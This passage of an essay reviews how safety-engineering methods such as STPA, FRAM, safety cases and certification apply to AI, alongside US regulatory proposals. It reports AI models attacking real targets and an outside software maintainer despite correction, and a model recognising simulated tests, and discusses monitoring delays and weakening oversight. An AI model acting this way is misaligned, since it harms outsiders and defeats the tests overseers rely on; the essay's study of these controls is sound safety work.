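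Kroll and colleagues also describe the "error budget", a practice that already works in the software industry. Engineers who run large internet services agree with managers on how much failure they will accept. A target of 99.9 per cent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up its budget, it delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they must explain why afterwards. The practice helps because managers commit to a limit before they face a deadline and are tempted to take a risk. It would be harder to apply to the more serious dangers of AI, because nobody has a measure of loss of control as simple as minutes of downtime.

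Kroll and colleagues are less convincing about testing and about models that cause harm unprompted. They write that complete testing would have revealed the Pentium division bug, but nobody can test a divider on every pair of inputs. They also reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. The July accident had causes they would recognise, such as open internet access and the lack of a dedicated monitor. But an investigator who asked only about those would not have asked why Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers corrected its mistaken beliefs.

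### STPA on a coding agent

Researchers have been applying STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe commands in a control system, to AI for some years. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys 31 papers that extended it to systems with machine learning. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to the development of image generators, and using either method on one part of the process took only 10 to 12 hours. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, wrote guidelines for using STPA on AI and tested them in three case studies, but complained that the AI community had been slow to adopt safety engineering. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, suggested that AI companies needed a more systematic approach.

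A more recent study covers a situation that worries many alignment researchers, in which an AI company uses its own model to write its software. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, constructed a typical company from public documents. They assumed that it already monitored its coding agents, restricted what they could do and had people review their code. The analysis went as follows:

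1. They listed six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.
2. They identified eight hazards. In one, the safeguards no longer match what the model can do.
3. They drew the control structure. A safety team oversees the programmers and can shut down an agent, the programmers direct the agents, and the agents change the code.
4. They looked for unsafe commands. For example, the safety team might shut down an agent only after it had done harm.
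5. They looked for explanations. The warning might reach the team late or not at all, or the team might know of the danger but have to wait for approval.

Monitoring delays matter because agents work quickly. Carlucci and colleagues mention a delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue 180. Every part of the system could be working as designed, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts might miss the danger.

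Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in companies' published safety policies. The policies named no person or team in charge of four kinds of action, including pausing or restricting a model. They named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may well have such people, but outsiders can't check.

STPA was less good at showing how working safeguards gradually weaken. For that, Carlucci and colleagues turned to the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work combine. They found four patterns:

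- Commercial pressure and fatigue loosen several safeguards at once. Reviewers have more code to read, exceptions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything.
- The company installs a new model overnight, while the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by agents become the standard by which people judge later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

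The first pattern is the problem of N-version programming again, with a shared pressure in place of a shared mistake.

The study appeared in June 2026, so the July accident at AISI is an unplanned check on it. The institute was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, which is an example of the mismatch between safeguards and abilities that the study describes. Most of the delay in stopping the runs came from a late warning rather than a slow decision. These matches are encouraging, but a study that lists eight hazards and four patterns is likely to match something in almost any accident. The study also drew its system boundary at the edge of the company, whereas the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked was an outsider.

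Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only public documents, so they couldn't confirm that any of these problems occur in practice. They didn't rank the problems, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They note that FRAM assumes machines behave consistently, an assumption they had to override for AI agents. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to evade the controls.

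Using language models for hazard analysis creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the software that manages such analyses. It finds that the model's instructions might change between runs, that a report might go out with unresolved errors, and that someone might tamper with the system description to steer the result. The software also uses voting, so it is vulnerable to shared errors, as other panels of language models are.

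### From reactors to AI safety cases

A hazard analysis lists dangers and ways to control them. A safety case uses such a list to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations from 1992, after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. The method was therefore already in use before the accident that spread it, which fits one of the predictions from the historical cases. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing the argument.

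AI researchers became interested in safety cases in about 2024, when AISI made them part of its research programme. Its researchers have since written templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and another for arguing that a company could control a model that tried to do harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. Anthropic has also published reports on the risk that particular models might sabotage its work. The first was a pilot in summer 2025, and reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview followed in 2026.

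A small safety case for releasing a chatbot might look like this:

- **Main claim:** Releasing the model will not significantly help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack.
- **Argument:** An attacker could use the model in only a few ways, and it is too weak at each of them to matter.
  - **Claim 1:** The list of ways is complete. *Evidence:* a hazard analysis that outside security specialists have reviewed.
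  - **Claim 2:** The model fails at tasks that represent each of them. *Evidence:* test results.
  - **Claim 3:** The tests show the most the model can do. *Evidence:* experts' attempts to get better results from it, and checks for deliberate failure.

The argument in a safety case is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the main claim. Without it, a reader might see many failed hacking tests and not notice that nobody had checked whether the model was performing as well as it could. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published AI example, which went straight from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0, a method for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves, to an argument of this type.

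A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to carry out an attack only while that remains true. Models in AISI's July exercise broke the rules against real targets, so a developer of a comparable model would have to argue that its safeguards hold or that it would not attempt an attack. Test results support this last claim less strongly than they support a claim of inability. If a model attacks nobody in 100 independent simulated runs, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below 3 per cent, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. A rate of 3 per cent would mean 30,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the simulation.

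Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for starting too late. The people who write them mostly test a finished model and argue that it's safe to release because they found nothing wrong. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that also covers monitoring after release and decisions during training, such as limiting what a model learns about weapons.

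### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A company writing a safety case sets out to argue that its model is safe, so it may look mainly for evidence that agrees. Glenford Myers saw the same weakness in software testing. Safety engineers call the worst results "paper safety", meaning documents that only approve a decision already made. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

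Feakins and colleagues reply that this objection fits the AI versions better than the original method. If engineers start the safety case early and record each hazard as they find it, they have to collect evidence about risks while they can still change the design. Writing a safety case also opens the reasoning to criticism. In the chatbot example, a critic could ask who had checked that the list of attacks was complete.

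This helps only if someone challenges the argument and the company listens. Kroll and colleagues report that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend scepticism throughout the process to counter confirmation bias. But they also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew that the disagreement wasn't sincere. Sincere critics can also fail to change a decision. In 1986, several engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but they could not stop the launch, and the shuttle exploded. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision.

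The reply is therefore sound in principle, but it depends on conditions that a safety case can't create by itself. A company can write an excellent safety case and still choose who reads it. This is one reason to give outsiders the power to inspect models or stop their release.

### Who may evaluate a model

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked the US Senate to mandate both government-set safety standards and independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that were before Congress by early December. In each, a new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

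| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who evaluates models** | Government staff inside AI companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| **What a developer needs** | To meet safety standards set by the government | Approval before releasing an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards to meet |

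None of the three is law. The White House has moved faster. Its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The choice between government and private evaluators depends partly on whether the government has enough staff to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that CAISI, the government centre for AI standards, would need enough people and tools to keep up with every major release. It adds that with only about five leading companies, government assessment might be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. The history of the Orange Book suggests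 that capacity could still be a problem, because the NSA's evaluation centre completed 76 evaluations in about 15 years, or roughly five a year. Five companies that each released four models a year would need 20 evaluations a year.

Private evaluators could add capacity and try different methods. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that "freezing" rules in place won't work, and calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for results. Competition might improve the methods, but a developer that chooses its own verifier might pick a lenient one. Much therefore depends on who licenses verifiers and what would make them lose their licences.

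Two features of the bills would avoid problems that the Orange Book had. The MONITOR Act's approval process would be mandatory for developers, whereas manufacturers could ignore the A1 rating if they thought too few customers wanted it. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have licensed the verifiers. Licensing verifiers, rather than endorsing particular tools, leaves them freer to adopt better ones, provided the regulations don't also prescribe how they must test.

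The July version did set one number. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. If a developer learned to train an equally capable model with half the operations, a model that had needed 1.5 × 10^26 would need only 0.75 × 10^26 and would fall outside the definition.

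### Auditing without an agreed standard

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Carlucci and colleagues report that no established risk management standard exists for general-purpose AI, although several people have started to draft one. They say IEC 63187, a standard in development, takes a modern approach to risk but isn't expected to deal fully with advanced AI. Car companies can use the safety levels in ISO 26262, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote their own levels for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. The developers that hire auditors by the White House's deadline will therefore have no shared standard for what those auditors should accept.

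A fixed list of tests may be the wrong way to fill the gap. One influential AI paper suggests turning the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, but Feakins and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of safety cases. British regulators typically set a goal and ask the company to show how it has met it, so the argument can change with the system. Aircraft makers have similar freedom under DO-333. Dobbe has a related worry about the European Union's AI Act, which relies on product safety standards, because a standard that certifies one model for every use can't account for where people use it.

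The prediction that certification freezes the tools it names therefore remains untested. Hashim and colleagues mention no specific test that the three bills would write into law, so the regulator or the verifiers would probably make most decisions about methods. The five-year comparison between listed and unlisted tools can begin only if one of them publishes a list of approved tools. A fixed list would probably do more damage in AI than it did in secure computing. Proof tools from 1983 were slow but still valid in 1990, whereas an AI test may lose its value once models can pass it easily or recognise it.

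### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

Some researchers object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In their view, defining it as engineering adds nothing if "engineering" only means trying to prevent harm. If the word means using engineers' methods, the definition excludes a good deal of work that clearly belongs to AI safety.

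Their examples include philosophical arguments that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would still seek power and resources. They also mention research on which values an AI system should follow, and proposals to license large training runs. None of this looks much like a hazard analysis, but some of it explains why anyone should worry about advanced AI.

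The licensing example is weaker than the others, because engineers who use STPA routinely include regulators in their diagrams. But the objection is right about values. An engineer can trace how a system might cause a loss once people have agreed what counts as a loss. Whether a chatbot should put a user's wishes above a stranger's interests is a question about what people want, and no method for checking a design can answer it.

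Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the field gives too little attention to present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and Kroll and colleagues would agree. But Kroll and colleagues want to move attention away from hypothetical disasters, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to cover both. Kroll and colleagues describe their argument as one about "jurisdiction", a term Andrew Abbott also used. They think AI developers have too much say over questions that safety experts and social scientists know more about. Jurisdiction clearly matters here, though it seemed to matter in only one of the six historical cases.

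Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the view they criticize from the more modest view that AI researchers should learn from safety engineering, which they don't argue against. The usefulness of the borrowed methods depends more on whether their assumptions hold for AI than on what the field is called.

### What the borrowed methods assume

| Assumption | Hazard analysis | Safety case | Certification | Does it hold for current models? |
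|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A known list of hazards** | No, it produces one | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **A stable system** | Until the next analysis | Until the next revision | Yes | No |
| **A specification** | Only of what must not happen | A definition of "safe enough" | Yes | Only for narrow uses |
| **The same behaviour in tests and in use** | Less, if the controls are outside the model | Yes, if it relies on tests | Yes, if it relies on tests | Doubtful for leading models |

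AI researchers disagree about which hazards a hazard analysis should include. Feakins and colleagues cite a definition of catastrophe that begins at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It is unclear how this definition applies to a model that has learned the wrong goal, because the fault may be the same in a harmless chatbot and in an agent that runs a power station, but only the agent could cause damage on that scale.

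Calculating risk as probability times severity also works poorly for very large harms. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a careful developer and a reckless one get the same result. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions when their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But the company still has to decide how much a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth.

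Certification depends most on a stable system because a certificate describes the product that the assessor saw. A new model, new instructions or a new connection to the internet can change an AI system overnight. STPA handles such changes better because an analyst can treat the change as a hazard, as Carlucci and colleagues did. It also doesn't need a full description of what a general-purpose model should do, since the analyst can start from a few losses that everyone wants to avoid.

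The most worrying assumption is that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. A valve can't detect an inspection and behave better for it, but GPT-6 Astra usually identified the results in AISI's simulations as invented. This ability weakens any safety case or certificate that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests. Controls outside the model, such as a network that blocks attacks regardless of the model's intent, depend on this assumption much less.

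These examples fit the prediction that borrowed methods fail where an unstated assumption does not hold, but they don't yet test it. Carlucci and colleagues took the first step by writing down the assumptions that AI agents might break, but nobody has measured how much their analysis reduces risk. Nor has anyone compared an AI system's actual safety with the level claimed in its safety case.

If the prediction is right, safety cases that depend mainly on how a model behaved in tests should fail more often than those that depend on controls outside the model. If both kinds held up equally well over several years, across similar models that could recognise tests, that would be good evidence against the prediction.
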